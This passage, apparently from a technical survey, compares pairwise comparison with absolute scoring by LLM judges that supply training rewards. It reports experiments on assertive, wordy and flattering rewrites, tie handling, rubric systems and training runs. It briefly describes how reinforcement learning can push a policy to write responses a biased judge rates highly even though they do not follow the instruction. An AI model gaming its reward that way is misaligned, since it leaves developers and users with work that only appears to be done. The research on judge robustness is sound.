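Order affects the reward less when the judge scores one response against one clear yes-or-no criterion per call. The judge then sees no rival response and no other criteria, and any remaining bias is about the same for every rollout. Using a five-level scale or listing many criteria in a single prompt loses part of this advantage. Comparisons can still provide a usable signal if the developer randomises or swaps the order of the responses, but close pairs will then produce more noise or more ties.

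## Experiments on length and tone

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether tone and wordiness sway a judge more when it compares two responses or when it scores one at a time, using the same judges in both formats.

### Rewriting the losing response

The researchers used MT-Bench conversations and four open judges. For each pair of responses, they recorded which one the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other, and asked the judge again. One kind of rewrite made the response more assertive, another made it wordier and more complex, and a third made it more flattering. They told o3-mini to change only the tone, keep every number and leave any mistakes in place. In one conversation, a user asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct answer is 38, but the original response gives 15, and the assertive version calls it "indisputable that 15 people boarded the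 bus".

For comparisons, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and combined the results. For absolute scores, the judge rated each response from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. The table shows how often the judge switched its preference to the rewritten response.

| Judge | Comparison, assertive | Comparison, wordy | Comparison, flattering | Separate scores, average of all three |
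|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% | 39.0% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% | 35.5% | 37.5% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 8.9% |

Overall, preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared responses and about 9% when it scored them separately. Larger judges' preferences did not consistently flip less often.

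The researchers measured how far each judge moved from its first verdict, not whether either verdict was right, so a flip isn't necessarily a mistake. They also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some flips may have happened because o3-mini polished clumsy answers from weak models such as LLaMA-13B. But both formats used the same rewrites, so the polishing doesn't explain the gap between them.

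The wordy rewrites are a poor test of length bias specifically, because the prompt asked for advanced vocabulary and intricate sentences but didn't ask for more words. The bus answer did still grow from 12 words to 20.

### Why a coarse score flips less often

Suppose a judge's underlying opinion of two notes to Marta is 5.9 for note A and 5.7 for note B, and an assertive rewrite adds 0.4 to note B. If the judge compares the notes, its preference flips from A to B, because B is now at 6.1. If it gives whole-number ratings, both notes get a 6 before and after the rewrite, so nothing flips, just as nothing would flip for a judge that gave every response a 6. The tone still influenced the judge equally in both formats.

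Tripathi and colleagues' figures suggest this matters, since their judges tied equally good responses far more often when scoring than when comparing. Weighted averages would rarely match exactly, so either the researchers rounded them or the judges put nearly all their probability on one rating. Such coarse scores could also have kept the flip rate on MT-Bench low even if the judges favored the new tone.

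*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate recorded speech, shows how scores can hide a preference that appears in direct comparison. When the researchers padded recordings with silence, one judge gave the padded and original versions identical scores in 84% to 86% of cases. When the same judge compared the two versions, it chose the padded one only about 7% of the time.

Responses with tied scores can also differ in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses in both formats. Although the scale ran from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one response was better according to the reference labels. When GPT-5 compared the responses in those pairs directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time.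 Its accuracy ranged from 66% where the quality gap was small to 94% where it was large.

But comparisons also produce winners when the two responses are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, picked 29 pairs of similarly good responses and had two small OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times. The models' average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority verdict for that pair.

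*PersEvalBench* (2026) measures the trade-off on 403 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair makes appropriate use of what the judge knows about the user and the other doesn't. When five judges rated the responses from 1 to 5, the better response scored higher in 63.0% of cases, the two tied in 35.9%, and the worse one scored higher in only about 1%. Comparisons favored the better response more often, in 89.0% of cases, but they also favored the worse one much more often, in about 11%.

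A judge's bias still affects the training reward when its scores are whole numbers. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.2 to the judge's underlying rating, and these ratings are spread evenly between whole numbers. The tone then raises the whole-number score by one point in a fifth of cases, so the average gain is still 0.2. Training pushes the policy towards assertiveness on fewer prompts, but the push on those prompts can be strong because GRPO can turn a one-point gain into a large advantage.

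### Making the worse response more assertive

An experimenter who knows which response is better can easily tell a robust judge from an insensitive one, because the insensitive judge won't reliably score the better response higher. Tripathi and colleagues ran such a test with prompts that set three formatting rules a program could check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote one response that followed all three rules and others that broke one, two or all three. It then made only the worse responses more assertive. In both formats, the researchers told the judge to go through the rules one by one and consider nothing else.

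This test used the two larger judges. Before the rewrites, they usually identified the better response in both formats. After the rewrites, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of the separate scores hardly changed.

This is better evidence for absolute scoring than the gap between 35% and 9%, because scores that were just insensitive to differences couldn't have kept ranking the better response higher. It is also much narrower, covering only one kind of tone, two judges and rules about formatting. At least one rewrite also changed more than tone. Its prompt required the word "innovative", which appears in the original response, labelled as breaking two rules, but not in the assertive version. If rewrites like this broke extra rules, the worse response should have been easier to spot.

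In this test, the judge had the rules in its prompt and gave each response a single holistic rating, which is closest to RaR-Implicit. The results therefore don't show how the usual kind of rubric reward, with a separate verdict on each rule, would have performed. All four judges also date from 2024.

Another experiment suggests that stable scores can still be wrong. The researchers ranked the six models that had written the MT-Bench responses, then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and less in the one based on scores. But the ranking based on scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, alongside GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, even though GPT-4 was probably the strongest of the six.

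### When comparison helps and when it misleads

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured judges' accuracy in both formats on ordinary and adversarial pairs. The 319 adversarial pairs came from the LLMBar test. In each, one response follows the instruction, while the other departs from it but looks more impressive. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench and from the chat section of RewardBench, another test of judges.

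| Judge | Adversarial, scored / compared | MT-Bench, scored / compared | RewardBench chat, scored / compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% / 36% | 52% / 61% | 76% / 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% / 68% | 62% / 67% | 92% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% / 78% | 55% / 68% | 89% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 86% | 52% / 69% | 90% / 94% |

Separate scores were more accurate on the adversarial pairs, and comparisons were more accurate on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain part of the difference on MT-Bench, where the judges gave whole-number scores. They can't explain much of it on RewardBench, because the scores there were weighted averages, which seldom tie, and comparisons still did better.

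The advantage of scoring on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 points with GPT-4o. If that trend continued, a strong judge would resist this kind of deception about equally well in either format, but four models from one company are weak evidence that it will.

In one case where a comparison went wrong, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One response listed many applications, and the other followed the instruction by describing a single robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the list for its breadth when it compared the two directly. When it first evaluated each response separately, it detected that the list didn't follow the instruction.

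Jeong and colleagues had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing one, then read 100 explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it chose. Some of the errors therefore came from how the judge weighed that flaw against the response's attractions.

The adversarial results may matter more for training than you would expect from how rare such pairs are in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, so a policy can learn to write responses that the judge rates highly even though they don't follow the instruction.

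### What newer judges do

Length seems to sway recent judges less than earlier ones when they compare responses. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 of their judges, including models released in early 2026. They contrast this with much larger effects in studies from 2023.

However, they didn't rewrite any responses, so a judge could favour length and still show a correlation near zero if the longer responses in the test happened to be worse. The researchers also used only one comparison prompt and caution against concluding that judges no longer have a length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a separate paper from the one by Shi and colleagues, reports that length bias varies by model family, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

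Tone still affects recent judges when they score one text at a time. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six models as reviewers of 504 papers from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The researchers made two rewritten versions of each paper, one that sounded more confident and one that sounded less confident. All six models gave the less confident versions significantly lower scores than the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the more confident versions higher than the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower. The other two models showed no significant difference between the more confident versions and the originals.

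These effects wouldn't cancel out under GRPO if some rollouts for a prompt sounded more confident than others. With any of the six judges, the policy would learn to avoid hedging, but whether it learned to exaggerate would depend on the judge.

The results for length are more encouraging when the judge has a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two current models, 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, marked answers against a rubric. Long answers did not get higher marks for their length, and short answers covered the whole range of quality. This is also a correlation, and it doesn't show how the same judges would have marked the answers without the rubric.

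None of these 2026 studies used one judge to both score and compare the same rewritten responses, so they don't show whether the large gap that Tripathi and colleagues found still exists with current judges.

### What length control measures

If naming the criteria makes comparisons more resistant to length, a policy trained on such comparisons should do well even after an evaluator corrects for length. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a reference model and reports the share that the model wins. A model can raise this raw win rate by writing longer answers if the judge favours them. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It fits an equation to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

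$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,L + c_x)$$

Here L is the difference in length, rescaled to between −1 and 1, and b is the effect of length on the verdict. The term c_x adjusts for the difficulty of prompt x, and a is the model's advantage apart from length and difficulty. Setting L to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a is 0.10, b is 0.50 and c_x is zero for every prompt. If the model's answers are all longer than the reference answers, with L at 0.6, the raw win rate is σ(0.40), or 60%. Setting L to zero lowers it to σ(0.10), or 52%. This correction changes the reported result but not how the policy was trained. It can remove deserved credit if longer answers win because they are more complete.

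*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results with this correction for a policy trained on comparisons with explicit criteria. The researchers built a general rubric from 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a model wrote criteria that explained the preference, and the researchers checked whether a judge using those criteria chose the preferred response. If it didn't, the model revised the criteria. The researchers then selected about 60 criteria with little overlap and grouped them under five headings.

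A judge used the rubric to compare pairs of responses and gave one overall verdict on each pair. Xie and colleagues used those verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without computing a separate reward. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark whose "style control" corrects for length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

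| Source of the preference labels | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| AI judge | 51.0% | 44.4% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Judge with Xie and colleagues' rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the rubric gained 2.8 points from the correction, while the other policies lost 4.8 to 8.5. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rubric, which includes clarity and conciseness, led the policy to improve its answers rather than lengthen them.

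The AlpacaEval results support that conclusion less strongly. A model that gains from length control probably writes shorter answers than the reference model. The starting model gained 2.7 points, but the policy trained with the rubric lost 0.6, which suggests that training made its answers longer. The policy trained with the AI judge gained 4.6 points, which gives no sign that its judge rewarded length. The gain on Arena-Hard may therefore come more from plainer formatting than from shorter answers.

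The comparison between policies is also loosely controlled. Xie and colleagues took every row except the last from another paper, so the policies may differ in their training prompts, judge and settings as well as the rubric. They didn't train a policy with the same judge and no rubric. Even if they had, an improvement could have come from the conciseness criterion alone, which a developer could just as easily write into a one-line principle.

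### Separate scoring or a named criterion

Jeong and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo give a rough idea of how much of the protection comes from each source. In one version, the judge wrote criteria specific to the prompt before comparing the responses. In another, it analysed each response in a separate call, then compared the two using both analyses. The table shows its accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

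| What the judge did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compared the responses | 36.1% |
| Scored each response separately | 52.4% |
| Wrote criteria, then compared | 53.9% |
| Analysed each response separately, then compared | 54.2% |
| Wrote criteria, analysed each response separately, then compared | 58.3% |

Scoring separately added 16 points, and writing criteria added 18 while keeping the pairwise format. The two gains probably overlap, because combining criteria with separate analysis added only 22 points in total. The table has no row for separate scores guided by criteria, the closest match to a rubric reward. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weak judge, and even its best result here is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

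The separate calls mattered for this judge. When it wrote an analysis of each response in the same format but could see both responses, its accuracy was only 37.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.2% either way, so a stronger judge seems to need separate calls less.

Telling a judge which criterion to use doesn't always prevent bias in a comparison. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to consider only the formatting rules and to ignore length, but an assertive tone still misled the judges when they compared responses. The judges gave one overall verdict, which tone could influence. Comparing responses separately on each criterion, as in Jia and colleagues' Open Rubric System, might reduce that influence, but none of these experiments tested that format.

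How much tone can affect the reward also depends on the criterion. Flattering Marta can't change whether a note has at most 25 words, but it can earn credit for courtesy, whether the judge compares two responses or scores one against a rubric.

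## Agreement with human preferences when the principles are the same

A judge that isn't swayed by padding or flattery can still choose the response that people like less. Researchers check this by counting how often the judge picks the response already labeled as better in each pair. To measure the effect of the format alone, the judge model and the guiding text have to stay the same. Jia and colleagues ran such a test on their Open Rubric System (OpenRS).

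### How OpenRS judges a pair

OpenRS starts from a general guideline, which Jia and colleagues call a meta-rubric. It lists qualities to draw on when writing criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and a respectful tone, but the judge doesn't score responses against it directly. Experts wrote the first version, and a language model proposed edits to it. A second model judged about 2,000 labelled pairs under each edited version, and the four versions whose judgments best matched the human labels went into the next round. After this search the guideline stayed fixed.

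For each pair of responses, the judge works through five steps in one prompt:

1. It analyses what the user is asking for.
2. It sets red lines for this request, covering safety, key facts and explicit instructions. For the note to Marta, the limit of 25 words would be one.
3. It picks out one to five decisive differences between the responses, without first imagining what a good answer looks like. Note A makes a specific request and note B doesn't, but A has 27 words and B has 21.
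4. It writes weighted criteria for this pair, based on those differences and the guideline.
5. It marks the pair on each criterion from −2 to +2. If only one response crosses a red line, the mark is −100 or +100.

Code outside the judge then computes the weighted average

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where v_k is the mark on criterion k and w_k is its weight. In the earlier example, note A won by +1.15 because the judge took off only one point for its length. If the word limit is a red line, the mark becomes −100 and, with the same weights, the average falls to −9.85. Note B now wins, although it never asks Marta to do anything.

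The OpenRS judge compares every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. When OpenRS supplies a training reward, it also checks each response separately for requirements such as word limits, so it isn't purely comparative.

### What the ablation separates

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Jia and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the judge in every row below.

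| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Both responses visible, differences not listed first | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Absolute scoring | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – | – |
| Full OpenRS with the first version of the guideline | 85.4 | 74.6 | – | – | – |

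Comparison beat absolute scoring on all four benchmarks, by margins ranging from 0.7 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, to 6.1 points on PPE. PPE comes closest to measuring what people prefer, because its labels are votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The other three benchmarks mostly test correctness, safety and instruction following.

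The measured effect of the format changes greatly when the guideline is held fixed. Jia and colleagues also ran Xie and colleagues' rubric with the same judge model and absolute scoring, and it reached 74.3 on JudgeBench. That is 17 points below full OpenRS, whereas the absolute version of OpenRS is less than one point below. Someone who compared only the two published systems could have attributed the 17-point gap to the format, when almost all of it came from other differences.

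Even with the same guideline, the absolute version probably differs from the full system in two ways. The judge scores each response without seeing the other, and it can't choose criteria to suit the differences between them. The row with criteria written from the prompt alone might separate these effects, since the judge chose those criteria before seeing either response. That row scored 86.2 and 75.5, about level with absolute scoring. On PPE, the two rows differ by about eight pairs out of roughly 1,200.

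The interpretation of this result depends on how the judge applied the criteria, which Jia and colleagues don't say. They present the row as a test of when to choose criteria, which suggests that the judge still compared the responses. If so, comparison with criteria fixed in advance was no better than scoring, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing the criteria after seeing both responses. If the judge instead scored each response separately, the row is a second version of absolute scoring, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of comparing the responses from the effect of choosing the criteria after seeing both.

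If the first reading is right, a developer might get much of the benefit while still scoring each rollout separately. The judge could read several rollouts, write criteria that capture how they differ, and then score each one against those criteria. The ablation did not test this, so it remains a guess.

The wording of the guideline mattered about as much as the format. Full OpenRS with the first version of the guideline scored slightly lower than absolute scoring with the refined version. Jia and colleagues refined the guideline by keeping the edits that did best on labelled pairs. If the judge compared responses during that search, as it does in the finished system, the refined guideline may suit comparison better than scoring.

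Ties could also change the size of the gap. On PPE, full OpenRS had an accuracy of 82.3% and declared a tie on 20.1% of pairs. These add up to more than 100%, so at least some ties weren't counted as errors. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the absolute scores tied or how they treated those ties.

### How much depends on the treatment of ties

Jiang and colleagues also ran both formats with the same models, as baselines for their own judge. In one baseline, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the responses. This pair averaged 71.3 over ten test sets when comparing responses and 42.1 when scoring them. In the other baseline, Qwen3-8B did both jobs and averaged 58.9 when comparing and 57.3 when scoring.

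A gap of 29 points for one judge and less than 2 for another is hard to explain by format alone. When Gemini scored responses from InfoBench, a test of instruction following, it was right on 44.8% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because many of its scores tied and the ties counted as errors.

Jiang and colleagues found that when their trained judge marked each criterion yes or no, the two responses often got the same total.

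| | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response scored higher | 312 | 255 |
| Tied | 140 | 115 |
| Preferred response scored lower | 36 | 74 |
| Accuracy if ties count as errors | 63.9% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy if ties count as half right | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy using the judge's probabilities | 83.6% | 70.9% |

The last three rows follow from their counts. Switching between the two treatments of ties changes the same judge's accuracy by 13 or 14 points. Giving ties half credit is fairer when the other format always picks a winner, because a judge that guesses on a close pair will be right half the time.

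The final row uses the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks, which breaks the ties. On InfoBench, this ranked the preferred response first in 98 of the 140 tied pairs, compared with 63 with random numbers. The researchers conclude that the probabilities carry information about quality. The IFBench results don't support that for tied pairs, since the preferred response ranked first in 68 of 115 with the probabilities and 67 with random numbers.

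### A test without human labels

Yu tested two current judges on flights by a program learning to land a simulated spacecraft. Each item described a flight in words and numbers, from some moment until its end, and the judge had to decide how well the flight met the goal of landing gently on the pad. Under the same instructions, the judge scored each description from 0 to 10, compared two descriptions, or ranked a whole group in one call. The simulator's own reward served as the correct answer, and ties counted as half right.

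| Judge | Scored separately | Compared in pairs | Ranked as a group | Pairs tied when scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Direct comparison covered only 823 of the 6,792 pairs. It agreed with human preferences more often than scoring did, by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite and 9.9 for Flash. Flash, the stronger judge, agreed more often than Flash-Lite when comparing but less often when scoring, because its scores clustered at a few values. It gave 731 of 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

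Ties explain only part of the gap here, because Flash's scores were less accurate than its rankings even on pairs that didn't tie. If half the pairs tie and earn half credit, an overall accuracy of 55.3% means that the scores were right on about 61% of the untied pairs. The rankings were right on 65.7% of all pairs, including the close ones. But when two flights were nearly equal in reward, every format was close to chance.

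The test is weak evidence about human preferences, because nobody was asked which flight was better. Some of the apparent errors look reasonable. Both judges often disagreed with the simulator about flights that ran out of time. In 76% of those flights, the spacecraft was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld its landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The instructions didn't mention that rule. The lead of 8 to 10 points may also not carry over to the letters and medical advice for which developers need a judge, because these are very different from short descriptions of position and speed.

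### Training a judge to score

Jia et al. and Yu used general-purpose models as judges without further training, but training on preference pairs can make absolute scoring much more accurate. Jiang et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and one to judge single responses against them. After a warm-up on examples labelled by GPT-5-mini, they trained the copies in turn by reinforcement learning. The rubric writer was given only the user's prompt. It earned a reward when the judge gave the preferred response a higher total score under its rubric, with a small bonus for the shortest successful rubric if the successful ones were long on average.

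| Judge | Format | Average of ten test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Scoring | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Comparison | 58.9 |
| After the warm-up | Scoring | 69.3 |
| After reinforcement learning (Rubric-ARROW) | Scoring | 73.1 |
| Five Rubric-ARROW runs combined by vote | Scoring | 75.6 |

Training raised the average for scoring by almost 16 points, about ten times the gap between formats in the untrained model. The trained scorer also did slightly better than the much larger pipeline of GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini did when comparing responses. Part of the improvement may come from scoring with probabilities, which removes most ties. Still, a judge that scores each response separately can evidently learn to reproduce preferences between responses.

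PaTaRM, a reward model from 2025, also learns from preference pairs to score single responses. Training rewards it for scoring the preferred response above the rejected one, and it adapts its criteria to the task.

Jia and colleagues compared OpenRS with Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary preference model trained on 26 million pairs, with both built on Qwen3-8B. OpenRS did much better on JudgeBench, scoring 89.5 against 73.4, but the preference model did better on the user votes in PPE, scoring 76.4 against 73.5. A judge of this size seems to have predicted human choices better when it had learned from many of them than when it compared responses under a written guideline.

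The same kind of training works for a judge that compares. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Rubric-ARM, also from Qwen3-8B. One model writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The other reads both responses, discusses them under each criterion and gives one overall verdict. Both models earn a reward when the verdict matches the human label. The researchers found that shuffling the order of the responses during training greatly reduced position bias. They report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-modelling benchmarks.

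Comparing Rubric-ARM with Rubric-ARROW would be an unusually well-matched test of the two formats. They use the same base model and source of training data, they train the judge and the rubric writer in turn, and several people worked on both. But Jiang and colleagues left Rubric-ARM out of their benchmark table. The 4.7% gain doesn't provide the comparison either, because it is relative to other systems, not to a version of Rubric-ARM that scores. Rubric-ARM does show that a judge comparing two responses can do well with criteria written before it sees them, at least after training.

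### Comparison guided by rubrics at a developer

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described a similar combination in its 2025 technical report on the Kimi K2 model. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs under several rubrics: a core set expressing the values the developers want, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of request. The model can weigh most of these against its own assessment of quality, so its verdict is closer to an overall judgment than to a sum of scores.

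Moonshot also keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its standards change as the policy improves. The developers acknowledge that their rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because some of the rules discourage hedging. Comparing responses can't correct this, since the preference comes from the rubrics. Moonshot chose comparison for a large model, but its report doesn't include a version that scored responses with the same rubrics.

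### Why benchmarks built from pairs may favour comparison

Chatbot Arena users see two answers side by side before voting. If only one includes a useful warning, the omission in the other is obvious and may decide the vote. A judge that compares the two answers can detect the same difference, while a judge that scores one answer has to identify the missing warning without the other for reference. This gives comparison an advantage at predicting votes, but people who use an assistant normally see one answer, and what bothers them about it may differ from what would decide a vote.

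The source of the labels can't explain all of comparison's lead, however. InfoBench and FollowBench were designed to check single responses against a list of constraints. Jiang and colleagues built pairs from them by sampling two responses to each prompt and using the benchmarks' own checkers to find violations. These labels don't depend on seeing the responses together, yet the untrained Qwen3-8B did better when it compared two responses than when it scored each one separately (74.6 against 69.9 on InfoBench and 63.0 against 57.5 on FollowBench). Ties among the scores may account for some of this difference.

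A benchmark pair is also a less demanding test than a training group. The judge orders two responses once, which doesn't show whether its verdicts on eight responses would be consistent. RewardBench 2 is a little closer to training, because the judge must rank one good response above several worse ones. On the two parts of it that Jiang and colleagues used, the untrained Qwen3-8B did better when scoring responses than when comparing them, with 27.0 against 21.9 on precise instructions and 62.9 against 56.6 on staying relevant. OpenRS reported the opposite on the full benchmark, so the advantage seems to depend on the judge and the prompt. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues had judges pick the best of a growing number of responses to 100 prompts. Rubric-ARROW, which scores responses, kept choosing ones close to the best available, while the choices of two other reward models got worse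 beyond eight candidates.

Benchmark pairs are also easier to judge than the pairs that come up in training. Full OpenRS tied on 6% to 20% of pairs in the four benchmarks, but when Jia and colleagues used it to train a policy, ties rose from about 30% to 45% of comparisons. The problem was more serious for Yu, who trained a policy to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, Yu tested whether the judge could tell a left landing from a right one, and it chose correctly in 98% of pairs. But early in training almost every flight crashed, so the judge mostly had to compare crashes with each other. When two crashes were close in quality, it was right only 53% of the time.

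## Training runs that change only the form of the judgment

The most direct test of the two formats is to train copies of one policy with the same judge, prompts and criteria, and change only whether the judge compares rollouts or scores them.

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues came closest to changing only the form of the judgment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write long answers to research questions using a web search tool. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven items for each question. Every run used the same questions, rubrics and judge (Qwen2.5-72B), with eight rollouts per question.

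In the implicit run, the judge gave each rollout one score from 0 to 10. In the explicit run, it scored each rollout separately on each rubric item, using the same scale. In the pairwise run, it compared every pair of rollouts using the whole rubric, and each rollout's reward was its win rate. The researchers tested the policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks, after one and two passes through the training data.

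| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.13 | – |
| One absolute score (implicit) | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| A score on each criterion (explicit) | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| A score on each criterion, normalised separately (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The implicit and pairwise runs are the best matched, because in both the judge gave one overall verdict guided by the same rubric. The implicit policy gained six points in the first epoch and lost them all in the second. The pairwise policy kept improving and finished 18 points ahead.

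### Normalising each criterion separately

The explicit run also fell well behind the pairwise run, but the GDPO run did not. GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, a method from January 2026. Ordinary GRPO adds up a rollout's criterion scores and normalises the total. GDPO first normalises the scores on each criterion within the group, then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

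Here r_{i,k} is rollout i's score on criterion k, w_k is the criterion's weight, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's scores on that criterion. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order of the rollouts within a group.

Suppose the judge scores four answers on coverage and insight, weighted equally. The coverage scores vary widely, but the insight scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

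| Rollout | Coverage | Insight | Advantage from the total (GRPO) | Sum of separate advantages (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.15 | +0.26 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.82 | +1.63 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.82 | −1.63 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.15 | −0.26 |

GRPO pushes hardest towards A, because the criterion with the widest spread dominates the total. GDPO pushes hardest towards B, which is good on both criteria. GDPO therefore addresses a problem Yang and colleagues describe, in which scores on some criteria vary so little that they hardly affect the reward. But GDPO also magnifies noise. If the insight scores differ only because the judge is inconsistent, those errors count for as much as real differences in coverage.

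In both explicit runs, the judge scored one rollout on one criterion at a time, so the 9.5-point gap between them after two epochs must come from how the scores were processed afterwards or from chance. With separate normalisation, absolute scores did as well as comparisons by the end of the second epoch. The pairwise run's nine-point lead over ordinary explicit scoring is therefore weak evidence that the judge needs to see two responses together.

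The researchers also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. After two epochs, it reached 37.38 with implicit scores, about five points above ordinary GRPO, and 37.51 with explicit scores, nearly four points below ordinary GRPO. Both policies scored far below the pairwise one.

### The extra point for correct formatting

Another difference between the runs could favour comparisons. Yang and colleagues combined the judge's reward with a format reward, which was 1 if a rollout followed the required layout and 0 if it didn't. In the implicit and pairwise runs, they added the two. Absolute scores often bunch together, whereas win rates spread across most of the range from 0 to 1, so the judge's reward can have more influence in the pairwise run.

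Suppose the judge ranks four rollouts A, B, D, C in both formats, and D breaks the layout rules.

| Rollout | Format reward | Absolute score | Advantage with scores | Win rate | Advantage with win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | +0.68 | 1 | +1.17 |
| B | 1 | 0.76 | +0.59 | 0.67 | +0.65 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.39 |
| D | 0 | 0.74 | −1.73 | 0.33 | −1.43 |

With absolute scores, the update reinforces A, B and C almost equally, although the judge rates C's content the worst. With win rates, it discourages C. If all four rollouts follow the layout, the format reward cancels out and this difference disappears. How much this difference affected the results therefore depends on how often rollouts failed to follow the layout. A developer could avoid the problem by stretching the absolute scores to the same range as the win rates before adding the format reward.

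### How the tournament works

The tournament method that Yang and colleagues propose produced the highest scores. In the simplest version, they shuffle the eight rollouts and pair them up. The judge picks the better of each pair, and each winner gets one point and advances to the next round. After three rounds, the overall winner has 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four rollouts none. In another version, the judge sees four rollouts at a time and picks two.

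One tournament gives only a rough ranking. If the two best rollouts meet in the first round, which happens one time in seven, the second-best gets no points and scores no higher than the worst. The researchers therefore repeat the tournament up to eight times with new draws, add up the points, and rescale the totals so that the best rollout in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. *ArenaRL* (2026), the paper that inspired their pairwise run, deals with unlucky draws by seeding its knockout tournament, using a preliminary ranking to keep the strongest rollouts apart in the early rounds.

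Repeated comparisons could give the tournament an advantage over the pairwise run, which compared each pair only once. If a rollout loses a comparison because of its position in the prompt, the judge may compare the same two rollouts again in a different order.

### How much depends on luck

As the number of tournament repeats grew, the results did not improve smoothly and then level off, which would be expected if repeating the tournament works by averaging out errors.

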